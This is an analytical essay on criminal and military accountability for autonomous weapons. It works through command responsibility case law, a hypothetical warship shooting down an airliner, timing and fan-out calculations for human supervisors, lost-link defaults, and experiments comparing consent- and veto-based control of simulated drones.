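Bo expects most failures to stop an autonomous weapon to be reckless or negligent, because the weapons are fast and hard to understand. If so, many cases will depend on the disputed question of whether recklessness is enough for guilt, and a national court that applies Protocol I might convict an operator whom the ICC would not.

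A similar difficulty arises when someone leaves a weapon running among soldiers and civilians without much caring which it hits. Neither treaty has a separate crime that fully matches the ban on indiscriminate attacks. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia and the ICC have prosecuted such attacks as attacks directed at civilians. Bo points out that this charge fits poorly, because an indiscriminate attacker usually risks hitting civilians rather than aiming at them.

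### Liability for a subordinate's crime

Commanders can commit war crimes directly, for example by ordering an attack on civilians. But they are often far from the killing, and prosecutors may struggle to show that they intended it. Command responsibility is meant for such cases. Article 87 of Protocol I requires commanders to prevent, suppress and report violations by the people under them, and Article 86 provides that a subordinate's breach does not absolve superiors who had enough information to see it coming and did not do what they feasibly could. Article 28 of the Rome Statute turns the doctrine into a rule for criminal trials. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, go through what a prosecutor has to prove under it:

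- The commander had effective control over the subordinates, meaning a real ability to prevent or punish their crimes. Rank alone is not enough.
- The subordinates committed a crime or were about to.
- The commander knew this or should have known it. Earlier tribunals asked whether the commander had information that gave some warning. ICC judges have read "should have known" more strictly, as a duty to go and find out.
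- The commander failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crime, or to refer it to the authorities.
- The crime resulted from the commander's failure to exercise proper control. Judges disagree about how close this link must be, and some have denied that the prosecutor needs to prove one.

Lawyers also disagree about what a convicted commander is guilty of. The Yugoslavia tribunal treated the offence as the commander's own neglect of duty, with a sentence proportionate to the crimes that followed. Article 28 makes the commander responsible "for" the crimes themselves, and most scholars and judges read that wording literally.

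The leading case on "necessary and reasonable measures" concerns Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose militia murdered, raped and pillaged in the Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003. ICC trial judges convicted him in 2016. They described necessary measures as those appropriate for meeting the commander's duty, and reasonable measures as those within the commander's material power. In 2018 the appeals chamber acquitted him by three votes to two, largely because the majority thought the trial judges had misjudged what a commander could have done from another country.

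The appeal judges held that a commander need not take every conceivable measure. As Buchan and Tsagourias explain the judgment, courts must consider the scale of the crimes, the reliability of the commander's information, and the difficulty of acting from a distance. Measures that fell short count against the commander only if the shortcomings were serious, the commander knew of them, and correcting them was possible and within the commander's authority.

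The warship's captain is aboard and could not rely on distance as Bemba did. But a captain elsewhere on the ship may be unable to do anything useful once a twenty-second countdown has begun. A court would then have to look at earlier measures, such as the choice of setting, the operator's training and the length of each watch. A captain who asked the navy for a longer countdown and was refused could argue that the fault was not the captain's to correct. That defence would be weaker if the captain was free to switch the system off near an air route.

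### The case that command responsibility fails

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with Harvard's human rights clinic, argues that command responsibility would seldom work for fully autonomous weapons. It supposes, for the sake of argument, that such a weapon is like a soldier under the commander's authority, and finds that nearly every part of the doctrine causes trouble:

- A weapon can kill civilians but cannot intend to, so it commits no crime for which its commander could be liable.
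- The commander would know about an unlawful attack in advance only if the weapon reported its choice of target before firing. Otherwise the prosecutor has to rely on earlier warning signs, and it is unclear what those would show. If one weapon mistakes a civilian for a soldier, that may or may not put commanders on notice about every weapon of the same model.
- The commander may be unable to prevent the attack, because the weapon acts too fast or the communication link has failed.
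- Nobody can punish a machine. A commander who can neither prevent an act nor punish it does not have effective control.

When a human soldier commits a crime without warning, the commander may escape liability, but a court can still convict the soldier. If a fully autonomous weapon commits the same act, there might be nobody to convict. Human Rights Watch warns that the weapon could go on committing such acts until someone knew enough to have a duty to stop it.

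A footnote in the Human Rights Watch report extends its argument to weapons with a human "on the loop" whose supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop. The report later excludes any weapon whose operator oversees its specific targets, can review them effectively and can veto them. Human Rights Watch therefore does not claim that real supervision leaves an accountability gap.

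It also does not show that real supervision closes the gap. Like a fully autonomous weapon, the warship's software cannot intend a crime. Real supervision adds a human subordinate, the operator, who might commit a crime by letting an attack proceed and whom the captain can order, warn and report. Whether that is enough depends on what the operator knew and had time to do, and the footnote does not specify how much supervision is too little.

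### Whether a weapon can be a subordinate

Buchan and Tsagourias try to remove the difficulty by treating the weapon itself as the subordinate. A commander gives it orders, restricts where it can operate, monitors it and can withdraw it, much as they would a soldier. Their argument concerns autonomous cyber weapons, programs that choose and attack targets in computer networks, but the same reasoning would apply equally to missiles.

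They think a commander can be liable even if the weapon has no guilty mind. If a soldier who is too mentally ill to be culpable kills civilians, a commander who could have prevented the killing and did not is still liable. They argue that a weapon's wrongful act is likewise enough to trigger the commander's duty. It also does not matter that nobody can punish a weapon, because the commander can repress its wrongdoing by having the fault corrected or taking the weapon out of service. This fits their view that command responsibility punishes commanders for their own neglect.

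They set a demanding standard for what commanders should know. Commanders cannot plead ignorance of technology, and must scrutinise what the weapon reports instead of trusting it. Reasonable commanders would not deploy a weapon where they could not control it or reliably predict what it would do. If the weapon reports that it is about to attack a civilian network, a court can infer that the commander knew. But they accept that a court cannot infer this if the report is unintelligible or the attack follows almost instantly, and that the commander may then have no time to prevent it. Their defence of command responsibility is therefore strongest for weapons under real supervision, which Human Rights Watch had already excluded from its argument.

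Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, rejects comparing a weapon to a soldier. To decide whether Bemba had effective control, the trial judges considered factors such as the power to promote and discipline troops, and whether the commander embodied the movement's ideology. These tests make sense only for people. Commanders also restrict, replace and withdraw ordinary weapons such as rifles, but this does not make those weapons subordinates. In response to the example of the mentally ill soldier, Spadaro argues that excuses apply to people in exceptional circumstances, whereas a machine can never have a guilty mind.

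The view that only people can be subordinates seems the better account of current law. If it is right, the captain's liability for a supervised weapon's attack depends on the operator's. An operator who had no time to understand the attack lacks the state of mind that a war crime requires, so there is no crime for which the captain could be liable as a superior. This result is awkward because, in the moral argument, blame that the operator does not deserve can pass up to the captain who left the operator without a real chance to intervene.

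### Control before and after the attack

In *Command Responsibility* (2021), Matthew Miller (a U.S. Army lawyer, not the philosopher Seumas Miller) notes that commanders control the operation as a whole but seldom each shot that their forces fire. He therefore proposes to define meaningful human control as whatever control commanders need to command responsibly. They must be able to understand what the weapon can and cannot do, limit at least when and where it operates, and investigate when it does something unexpected.

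Like Wood, Matthew Miller would allow a fallible tank-hunting weapon to operate unsupervised within strict limits, such as on a stretch of road far from any town. Closer to a town, the law may require a human to supervise it, but Miller would not let commanders count on supervision that is likely to fail for legal purposes. An enemy can jam the link between the weapon and its supervisor, so the commander must decide in advance whether the weapon should keep attacking or stop if it loses contact. If its designers provided no way to set this, the commander will probably have to plan as if the weapon were fully autonomous.

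If a guided bomb goes astray because of a fault that nobody could have foreseen and kills civilians, probably nobody has broken the law. The commander must still have the fault investigated, and may be criminally liable for continuing to use the bombs without an investigation. Matthew Miller thinks that the same rule can govern autonomous weapons, and that a mistake is truly unforeseeable only the first time it happens.

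This seems too optimistic. A weapon's second mistake may look nothing like its first, and a software update may introduce new ones. Another ship's crew may have made the first mistake and never reported it. Even if the rule worked perfectly, the first mistake could be an attack on an airliner full of people. The rule does prevent the excuse from lasting. Spadaro agrees that a first malfunction puts both operator and commander on notice, so either may have the required state of mind if they carry on.

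Eric Talbot Jensen, a law professor, and Carolyn Sharp, a law student, connect the commander's liability more directly to the power to halt. In the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, they argue that armed forces will use weapons that operate without people and should build in a way for people to take back control. They recall a Soviet officer whose computers reported incoming American missiles with the highest confidence, but who correctly judged it a false alarm and did not report an attack. They write that commanders who cannot at least turn a weapon off "cannot be held responsible for an errant system", and that being able to take back control justifies the responsibility that comes with command.

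Taken literally, their claim would reward a commander for choosing a weapon without an off switch. Existing law does not go that far, because the duty to take precautions also covers the choice of weapon, and someone who launches an unstoppable weapon to kill civilians is plainly guilty. The opposite claim, that people can be held responsible because they can step back into the loop, holds only if they can do so in time. Jensen and Sharp themselves foresee that people will hesitate to overrule a machine that is usually right, and they want armed forces to train against this hesitation. They would also hold people responsible for wrongly overriding a weapon, but not when the decision was justified in the circumstances, whatever its results.

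### Punishment for negligence

Armed forces can punish carelessness that falls well short of a war crime. Under American military law, for example, a service member can commit the offence of dereliction of duty through simple negligence. The prosecutor has to show that the accused had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and neglected it. The prosecutor does not have to prove that anyone meant to harm civilians or that a subordinate committed a crime. A superior can also reprimand an officer or remove them from command without a trial.

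Military discipline can hold people responsible when the law of war crimes does not, including people far from the weapon's controls. Matthew Miller suggests that if a commander misused a weapon because headquarters had overstated its reliability, the armed forces could discipline the higher commander for failing to train subordinates properly. As with the Kabul drone strike, however, commanders decide whether to punish anyone, and the punishment may bear little relation to the number of people killed.

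Victims' families have little chance of suing themselves, at least in the United States. Human Rights Watch notes that the government is immune from claims over combat activities. This immunity prevented passengers' relatives from suing after the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

### Whether human error leaves the same gap

The law also lets people escape conviction for mistakes that involve no autonomous weapon. Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer, made this point in a 2023 article, to which Bo (2025) replied in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (AWS stands for autonomous weapon systems). A soldier does not commit a war crime by destroying a civilian vehicle in the honest belief that it is an enemy tank, or by firing a normally reliable missile that malfunctions. Heller argues that an accountability gap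 counts against autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the existing gap, and he expects it to be smaller because he thinks the weapons will misidentify fewer targets.

The American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, on 3 October 2015 illustrates his point. An AC-130 gunship with a human crew fired on the hospital, which was run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières, and killed 42 people. The crew were looking for another building, which the Taliban had seized. According to the American military's investigation, they had taken off without the usual briefing and one of their communications systems had failed. When the coordinates they had received led them to an open field, they settled on the hospital because it resembled the description of their target.

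About a minute before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters. Staff there had a list of protected sites that included the hospital, but did not notice the match. Hospital workers reached American forces by phone during the attack, but commanders understood the mistake only after the aircraft had stopped firing. The investigators found that people had broken the law of armed conflict but had not committed a war crime, because none of them knew that the building was a hospital. The military disciplined sixteen people and brought no criminal charges.

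People chose the target, fired the weapon and had a chance to call off the attack, but nobody faced trial. Heller therefore seems right that the accountability gap does not depend on a machine making the choice. The gap arises because the law of war crimes mainly covers people who intend to do wrong or know they are doing it. Supervision does not guarantee criminal accountability, because a supervisor who honestly fails to notice a mistake is in much the same legal position as a gunner who honestly makes one.

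Bo accepts that the existing gap is real, but not that it is inevitable or that anyone can neatly compare it with the gap for autonomous weapons. Armed forces publish too little about how often people misidentify targets. Human and machine errors also combine, so it may be impossible to say whose error killed the victims. In Kunduz, a failed communications system, a missed briefing and an unchecked list each contributed. Bo cites the lawyer Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan, who describe how the word "mistake" can hide failures throughout the targeting process. The analyst blames pressure from the commander, the commander blames the analyst's information, and both can believe they did nothing wrong.

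Each of them can also blame the weapon if it chooses its own targets. Bo expects prosecutors to focus increasingly on failures of supervision, and worries that courts will hold operators responsible when they had little control. No court has yet tried anyone for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon, so it is too early to say whether courts will do this.

### What the warship's operator and captain would face

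Suppose the warship is in an armed conflict, since war crimes can occur only in one, and its software has mistaken an airliner for a missile. The captain had set the ship to fire unless someone objects, and had left the console to the operator. The countdown to firing lasts twenty seconds.

If the operator recognised the airliner after five seconds and let the countdown run out, they clearly broke the duty to cancel the attack. They had time to act and were practically certain that civilians would die. A national court that accepts crimes by omission could convict them of a war crime. A conviction at the ICC is less certain, because of the dispute over whether its statute covers omissions. If the operator only suspected that the object was an airliner, the case depends on recklessness, which makes a conviction at the ICC unlikely. Either way, the operator could face a military charge for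 neglect of duty.

The captain's liability then depends on what the captain knew and did. If the operator called out "that's an airliner" and the captain did nothing, the captain had the same duty as the operator to cancel the attack and might be guilty of the same crime. A captain who was asleep and had no reason to distrust the operator did not fail to prevent the crime, but must still report it afterwards and could be liable under Article 28 for covering it up. A captain who knew that the operator had talked of letting airliners burn should have taken the operator off the console.

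If the operator recognises the airliner with half a second left and cannot reach the abort button in time, they have committed no crime, because they could not have done what the law required. Nor were they negligent, unless they were slow through their own fault.

Since the operator has committed no crime, the captain is not liable for one as the operator's superior. Buchan and Tsagourias could reply that the weapon was the subordinate, but the prosecutor would still have to show that the captain knew or should have known what it might do and could have prevented it. There is a better case against the captain for deciding to use this setting. If the captain knew that airliners crossed the area and that nobody could identify one within twenty seconds, then by using the setting there the captain at least failed to take precautions. That decision might also be reckless enough for a war crime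 under Protocol I, though probably not under the Rome Statute. If the captain merely neglected to find out, the captain would probably face military discipline. If the navy had said that twenty seconds was plenty, and the captain had no reason to doubt it, the inquiry should move on to whoever gave that assurance.

Finally, suppose the operator is looking at a phone and never sees the airliner. They had time to stop the attack but did not know they needed to. Their inattention may breach the duty to take care, but it is not a war crime, because they neither intended to kill civilians nor knew they were doing so. Looking away on purpose, to avoid having to decide, would be closer to recklessness. For ordinary inattention, the realistic charge is neglect of duty, and even that may fail if the captain had assigned the operator three consoles or kept them on watch for thirty hours. An operator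 who watches the screen and fails to act is therefore more exposed to a war crimes charge than one who does not watch at all.

The operator's lack of knowledge also protects the captain. Even a captain who knew that this operator spent every watch on the phone would probably escape command responsibility, because the operator's carelessness was not a war crime. The captain could still be guilty of neglecting the duty to supervise the crew, or of recklessly relying on an operator who was not watching. If the ship had already fired on one airliner under the same operator, the captain would find it much harder to claim ignorance of the risk.

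## Calculating whether a supervisor has time to intervene

Anyone can estimate whether the warship's operator had time to stop a particular shot if they know how fast the object was moving, how far away the radar detected it and how long people take to check a track. Similar calculations show how many weapons one person can supervise and how much that person changes what the weapons do.

### The time condition

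A supervisor has a real chance to intervene only if this holds:

time available > time to notice + time to assess + time to decide + time to send the halt + time for the halt to take effect

Both *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) and *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) list having enough time to understand and decide as a condition of meaningful human control.

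Suppose the warship's radar detects an object 24 km away, flying straight at the ship at 300 metres per second, a little under the speed of sound. (All the figures for the warship are illustrative.) It would arrive in 80 seconds. If the ship must fire before the object comes within 6 km, it has 60 seconds to do so. The software takes 10 seconds to establish a track that the operator can see, and a halt takes 5 seconds to send and take effect. That leaves 45 seconds for the operator to notice, assess and decide. At 15 seconds per track, the operator can check three tracks in turn.

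| | Object at 300 m/s | Object at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time until it reaches the ship | 80 s | 27 s |
| Time until the ship must fire | 60 s | 20 s |
| Tracking | 10 s | 10 s |
| Sending the halt and having it take effect | 5 s | 5 s |
| Time left for the operator | 45 s | 5 s |
| Tracks the operator can check | 3 | 0 |

Tripling the object's speed cuts the operator's time to a ninth rather than a third, because tracking and halting still take as long as before. Airliners fly at less than 300 metres per second, so the operator would have enough time to check a lone airliner heading for the ship. But if it appears along with three missiles, the operator can check only three of the four tracks and may not get to the airliner.

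Real defences work on similar timescales. TPUB's *Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS)*, a training text on an American naval system, puts the time between detecting an anti-ship missile and engaging it at less than a minute. Boord and Hoffman's *Missile Defense Problem* gives the example of a missile that a ship detects 56 km away. If the missile and the ship's interceptor fly at the speed of sound, and the ship takes 10 seconds to react, they meet 26 km out, after the interceptor has flown for 76 seconds. If the missile flies three times as fast, they meet 11 km out, after the interceptor has flown for 33 seconds. Attackers can shorten the time further with missiles that fly below the radar's horizon or use materials that absorb radar.

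The warship's position is worse than the table suggests because the interceptor takes time to reach its target. If the interceptor flies at 300 metres per second and the ship fires when the slower object is 6 km away, they meet 3 km from the ship. To meet the faster object at the same distance, the ship must fire when it is 12 km away, because the object covers 9 km during the interceptor's 10 seconds of flight. The object reaches that point 13 seconds after detection, but tracking and halting alone take 15 seconds. With an interceptor that accepts an abort order in flight, the supervisor would regain some of this time.

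The ship's countdown may also leave the operator less time than the object's speed allows. A twenty-second countdown leaves 15 seconds after subtracting the halt's delay, even if the object is slow enough to allow 45. The captain may want a short countdown so that the ship can fire again if the first shot misses. But 15 seconds is too little if it is only the median time for a check, because the operator will then be late half the time, probably with the confusing tracks that most need checking.

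In *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, Jacqueline Viteznik, an analyst at the American policy group ARI, proposes a law requiring at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. She bases the figure partly on studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. On the warship, the delay before a halt takes effect would use up all five seconds. The proposal would not protect the ship's operator anyway, because it exempts defences against incoming munitions and lets commanders waive the minimum. It would rule out some attacks that nobody could review, but Viteznik calls five seconds a minimum and expects many missions to need longer.

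Other proposals use vaguer wording. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) cites a survey by Amanda Musco Eklund of Umeå University, which found that some writers ask for "sufficient time" to intervene and others for the possibility of intervening "at any point in time". An abort button that always works would satisfy the second wording, which sounds stricter, even if the operator never had time to find out whether to press it.

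### Supervising several weapons at once

Researchers call the number of machines that one person can effectively control "fan-out". Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, start from a simple formula that earlier researchers had developed for ground robots:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long an operator can ignore a machine before its performance drops too far, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to restore that performance. If a drone can operate unattended for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, one person can control five drones, because 60 seconds is enough time to attend to the other four.

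*An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme and Cummings, 2007) lists the assumptions behind this calculation: machines never queue for attention, the operator is never idle while one needs help, and the operator always turns to the right one. The operator in the example would also have to work every second, but Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance fell markedly once people were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Three drones would keep the operator busy 60 percent of the time, and four would do so 80 percent of the time.

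Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone waits an average of 15 seconds for the operator's attention, the limit in the example falls from five drones to three. In an experiment to measure real waits, twelve people each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against enemy air defences. In one version of the task, the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds. Waiting lowered the predicted limit by 36 percent in this version and by up to 67 percent in the others.

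Most of the waiting happened because operators had not realised that a drone needed attention. These lapses averaged 264 seconds across the experiment, compared with 35 seconds for waits in a queue. A lapse of that length would last nearly nine times as long as a 30-second veto window. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. The experiment also measured delays, not whether people vetoed the right attacks.

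The formulas also understate the effect of waiting under veto, because a drone attacks if the operator is too busy to stop it. Suppose an operator supervises three drones, each of which proposes an attack every 75 seconds, and has 20 seconds to stop each attack. A check takes 15 seconds, so the operator must start it within 5 seconds of the proposal. If the proposals come at random moments, the operator will be too busy with another drone to check in time about a quarter of the time, even though three drones are within the limit.

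One operator can control many more machines by sending a single command to a group. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier work in which one operator could command eight to twelve robots, and explains that group commands reduce the time spent on each robot. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) describes a system from a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, meant to let one person deploy and monitor up to 250 air and ground vehicles. At 15 seconds each, checking all 250 once would take over an hour. The operator of an armed swarm that size could call off the whole attack, as in Miller's naval battle, but could not review each target.

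### When the link fails

The warship's operator is aboard, but a drone's operator depends on a radio link to receive information and send the halt command. If each transmission takes two seconds, the operator sees a picture that is two seconds old, and the halt arrives two seconds after they send it. Together, these delays leave the operator four seconds less to decide and act. If the link fails completely, they cannot halt the drone, however long its countdown.

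If the drone stops attacking by default when it loses contact, a broken link has the same effect as a halt. If it continues by default, the operator can veto attacks only while the link works, and responsibility for later attacks falls on whoever chose that default or sent the drone where the link was likely to fail.

A drone that is supposed to stop when it loses contact needs a way to detect the loss. Suppose the operator's console sends it a signal every second, and the drone treats the link as broken after three seconds without one. It could still attack during those three seconds, when nobody could abort the strike. To prevent this, designers could make the drone check for a fresh signal immediately before firing. The signal should also confirm that the operator is receiving the drone's picture, because an operator whose screen is blank has no reason to press the abort button, even if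 it works.

This problem is easier for civil drones. CFI Notebook's *Lost Link* recommends that operators plan in advance what route a drone will fly if it loses contact, where it will circle, and where it will end its flight if they cannot recover it. These defaults are meant to be the safest available. A weapon that stops when it loses contact may protect civilians but leave soldiers undefended, and an enemy who knows that it stops can disarm it by jamming.

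This gives armed forces a strong reason to prefer weapons that continue after losing contact, especially where jamming is routine, as it is in Ukraine. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) calls lost communications the strongest military case for autonomy, but notes that nobody can then recall the weapon if it makes a mistake. *GURU* (2026) describes an earlier DARPA programme in which one commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, including in trials with communications switched off. While communications were off, the commander might still have been responsible for the mission but could not have usefully supervised it.

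If communications fail, a compromise is to let the weapon finish attacks that a human has already reviewed but start no new ones. The Department of Defense took a similar approach in the 2012 version of its directive, which required that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms not choose new targets by themselves if communications failed. A supervised weapon normally chooses its own targets, so its designers would have to make it stop doing so when the link goes down.

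They also have to decide when the weapon may start attacking again. A Modern War Institute article discusses what evidence a machine should need before it regains a lost permission, and warns that an enemy could manipulate this recovery. A drone that resumes as soon as it receives any signal might begin a new attack before the operator has worked out what changed during the interruption.

### The effect of rare errors

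An operator with enough time and a working link may still have little reason to use the halt. Suppose the weapon is wrong in 5 of every 1,000 attacks. The supervisor catches 80 percent of the errors, but also wrongly halts 5 percent of the correct attacks:

- Of the 5 wrongful attacks, the supervisor halts 4.
- Of the 995 correct attacks, the supervisor halts about 50.
- Only 4 of about 54 halts are right, or roughly 7 percent.

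The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which updates a probability given new evidence. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, apply the same rule to operators who receive a machine's assessment of a target. The supervisor in the example is good at spotting errors, but correct attacks are so common that even a small rate of false alarms produces far more wrong halts than right ones.

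Supervisors who find out whether their halts were correct will learn that nearly all were mistakes, and will probably become reluctant to halt attacks. Many will never see the weapon make an error. Someone who supervises 100 attacks has about a 60 percent chance of seeing none.

These halts are still worthwhile if a wrongful attack is more than about 12 times as bad as a wrongful halt, because they prevent one wrongful attack for about every 12 correct attacks they stop. Shooting down an airliner might be more than 12 times as bad as letting a surveillance drone escape, but perhaps not more than 12 times as bad as letting a missile hit the ship. Douer and Meyer's formula for the best threshold similarly weighs how rare each kind of object is against how bad each kind of mistake is.

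Armed forces could easily misread the figures and reward supervisors for how often their halts are right, even when more wrongful attacks go ahead. Suppose a supervisor becomes more reluctant to halt attacks and, in 1,000 attacks, wrongly halts only 5 correct ones and catches only 2 of the 5 errors. The share of halts that are right rises from 7 percent to 29 percent, but three wrongful attacks go ahead instead of one.

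The weapon's average error rate can also mislead a supervisor about how often it errs in a particular place. If the weapon is wrong in 5 of every 100 attacks near an air route, about 46 percent of the original supervisor's halts there would be right. An operator who knows this should be much more willing to halt an attack. If the captain knew the ship was approaching an air route and did not tell the operator, the captain shares responsibility for the operator's misplaced trust in the software.

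### How much the supervisor contributes

Douer and Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, developed the ResQu model to measure how much a human contributes to what a partly automated system does. They call this contribution "causal responsibility" and distinguish it from the duties that someone's role gives them. They worry that an operator may have the duty to prevent an outcome but very little influence over it. Their general formula is:

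Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) ÷ H(Z)

Z is what the system finally does. The Ys are the information the machine acquires, its analysis, and the action it selects. H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in which a fair coin toss has 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. The vertical bar means "once we know". The formula gives the share of the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once we know everything the machine did. In the model, only the human can account for that remainder. A score of 0 means the machine determines the outcome, and a score of 1 means the outcome is independent of the machine.

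For a weapon that labels each object and lets the human decide whether to attack, the formula reduces to H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z), where Y is the label. Suppose the warship detects 100 objects, and the software labels 20 as targets and 80 as harmless. The operator halts 2 of the 20 attacks and attacks none of the objects labeled harmless, so the ship attacks 18 objects.

1. Before we know the labels, an object has an 18 percent chance of being attacked. The uncertainty is 0.68 bits.
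2. If the label is "harmless", the ship never attacks, so no uncertainty remains.
3. If the label is "target", the ship attacks 90 percent of the time, which leaves 0.47 bits. This applies to a fifth of the objects, so the average is 0.094 bits.
4. The operator's score is 0.094 ÷ 0.68, or about 14 percent.

The calculation must include the objects the software labels harmless. If it covered only the 20 targets, every object would have the same label, so the label would provide no information and the operator would score 100 percent for halting even one attack.

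Douer and Meyer apply the model to a rational operator who combines the software's label with their own observations. If the software is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's score falls below 20 percent, because it usually makes sense to follow the software. If it is three times as good, the score is close to zero. Operators contribute more if they have an independent source of information, such as the airline timetable, or if they weigh the possible mistakes very differently from the software's designers and so have reason to disagree with the software.

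From this, Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". That seems right if the human has nothing to add. But an operator with a low score may still be to blame. One who recognises every airliner and lets the ship fire anyway scores zero, as does one who never has time to look. An operator can also score high without using good judgement. One who picked the two halts at random would also score 14 percent, and one who halted half the attacks at random would score 43 percent.

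The model also ignores time, so weapons that need consent and weapons under veto can get the same score. The two arrangements differ a great deal once the operator runs out of time, though Douer and Meyer take the equal scores as a sign that they may differ less than people think. In the warship example, if the operator has time to check only half of the 20 attacks and halts 1 instead of 2, the score falls from 14 to 8 percent.

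### What the models leave out

A ResQu score is an average over many possible events, while an inquiry has to judge one attack. Douer and Meyer contrast it with an earlier measure by the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern that applies to a single event. It gives a person a score of 1 ÷ (N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that person's choice made the difference. If the operator could have stopped the warship's shot alone, N is 0 and the score is 1. If a halt needed both the captain and the operator to press a button and neither did, each scores a half. This measure suits a single attack better, but it does not account for whether either of them knew that the target was an airliner.

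The calculation about rare errors treats each attack as a separate event with the same chance of going wrong. But errors may come in clusters, for example because a software update makes the ship mistake every airliner of one type for a missile. An operator who catches the first error can then shut the system down and prevent the rest, which makes the ability to halt an attack more valuable than calculated. That ability is less valuable than calculated if the same confusing display misleads the operator each time.

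The formulas also treat as fixed the choices made by commanders and designers, such as how many drones the operator supervises, how long the countdown lasts and what the weapon does without a link. Those choices could largely determine who dies even when the operator's ResQu score is zero.

Navies can estimate most of these figures before a ship sails by timing crews in exercises and measuring how long a halt takes to work. A captain could therefore learn beforehand that the operator will have 5 seconds for a check that takes 15.

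## Experiments on people who supervise automated systems

Timing a crew shows only whether an operator could stop an attack. An operator with forty-five seconds to act may still fail to stop it, because they are busy with another task or because they believe the software's wrong label even while looking at an airliner. Psychologists and engineers have studied such failures since the 1940s, mostly with students, pilots and air traffic controllers in simulators. Much of the evidence is old, and little of it comes from people who supervise real weapons.

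### Consent and veto compared

Researchers in this field call consent "management by consent" and veto "management by exception". In 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared manual control, consent and veto by having people control up to four simulated drones. Cummings and Mitchell report in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that consent produced the best performance and awareness of the situation. But Ruff and other colleagues found no difference in a further study in 2004.

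Cummings and Mitchell's own experiment, which supplied the waiting times for the fan-out calculation, also counted attacks on the wrong targets. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, give the details. Nine of the twelve participants were air force officers or trainees, but none had operated a military drone. After about two hours of training, each ran two half-hour missions, a quiet one with 7 unexpected events and a busy one with 13. The software came in four versions, with three people using each:

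- A table of text listed each drone's schedule, and the operator armed and fired every weapon.
- A coloured timeline replaced the table, and the operator still armed and fired.
- The timeline also warned of busy periods ahead and suggested how to spread out the work. The operator still armed and fired.
- In the veto version, the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator objected.

Headquarters sometimes took a target off the list, announcing the change with a red message and a sound. If a drone destroyed that target anyway, the experimenters counted a wrongful attack. There were eight wrongful attacks, one in the quiet missions and seven in the busy ones. Each busy mission was meant to include three chances for this error, so people made it about one time in five in those missions.

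Mitchell and colleagues write in their summary that the veto version led to more of these errors, but their statistical test does not support this. The p-value was 0.878, so differences at least this large would turn up by chance almost nine times in ten if the version made no difference. Operators with the text table, who fired every weapon themselves, did about as badly as those with a veto. Cummings and Mitchell attribute the errors under veto to automation bias, but the operators who fired manually had no firing software to defer to, so both groups may have just missed the message. The experiment gives better evidence that a heavy workload leads to wrongful attacks.

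The experiment also does not cleanly compare consent with veto, because the software never proposed an attack and waited for approval in any version. Cummings and Mitchell treat the third version as the closest to consent, although its suggestions concerned the schedule rather than the shooting. That version produced the worst scores in the busy mission, mainly because people kept asking headquarters for later deadlines and neglected the drones that needed immediate attention. Since this problem came from a scheduling aid, it is hardly evidence against consent.

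In the busy mission, users of the veto version scored significantly higher than users of the third version, but not significantly higher than users of the other two. Observers also rated them best at following what was happening. That may be partly because observers marked people down when drones sat idle at a target, and a drone that fires by itself spends less time idle. Users of the veto version were no better at predicting what would happen next, and they answered their commanders' questions as slowly as people with the text table. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that these users had to work harder to keep up with events they weren't directly involved in.

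Some people in the busy mission could not keep up with the work. One attended to only two of the four drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to control all four, missed six targets and left one drone circling for nearly five minutes. Ignoring some of the drones worked better here, but if drones attacked unless a person vetoed the strike, the ignored ones would go on attacking.

Requiring consent has its own weakness, because people approve things they have not understood. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. In each descent, either the instructions had incompatible goals or the aircraft's computer proposed to carry them out in the wrong way. The pilots often failed to notice the problem and let the computer proceed,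 especially when short of time. They did worst when the computer was about to do more than they expected.

An operator's "yes" is therefore weak evidence that they knew what they were approving. The experiment had no veto condition, so it cannot show whether requiring approval or allowing a veto lets more errors through.

Pilots prefer consent, mostly because it keeps them in control. In *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, this preference shifted towards veto when time was short, the workload was high or the task was less critical. Shooting at aircraft is a critical task, but a ship under missile attack has little time and a high workload, so a navy that chooses veto for its defences is responding to the same pressures as the pilots. In the survey, 78.2 percent of pilots said that automation had surprised them at some point.

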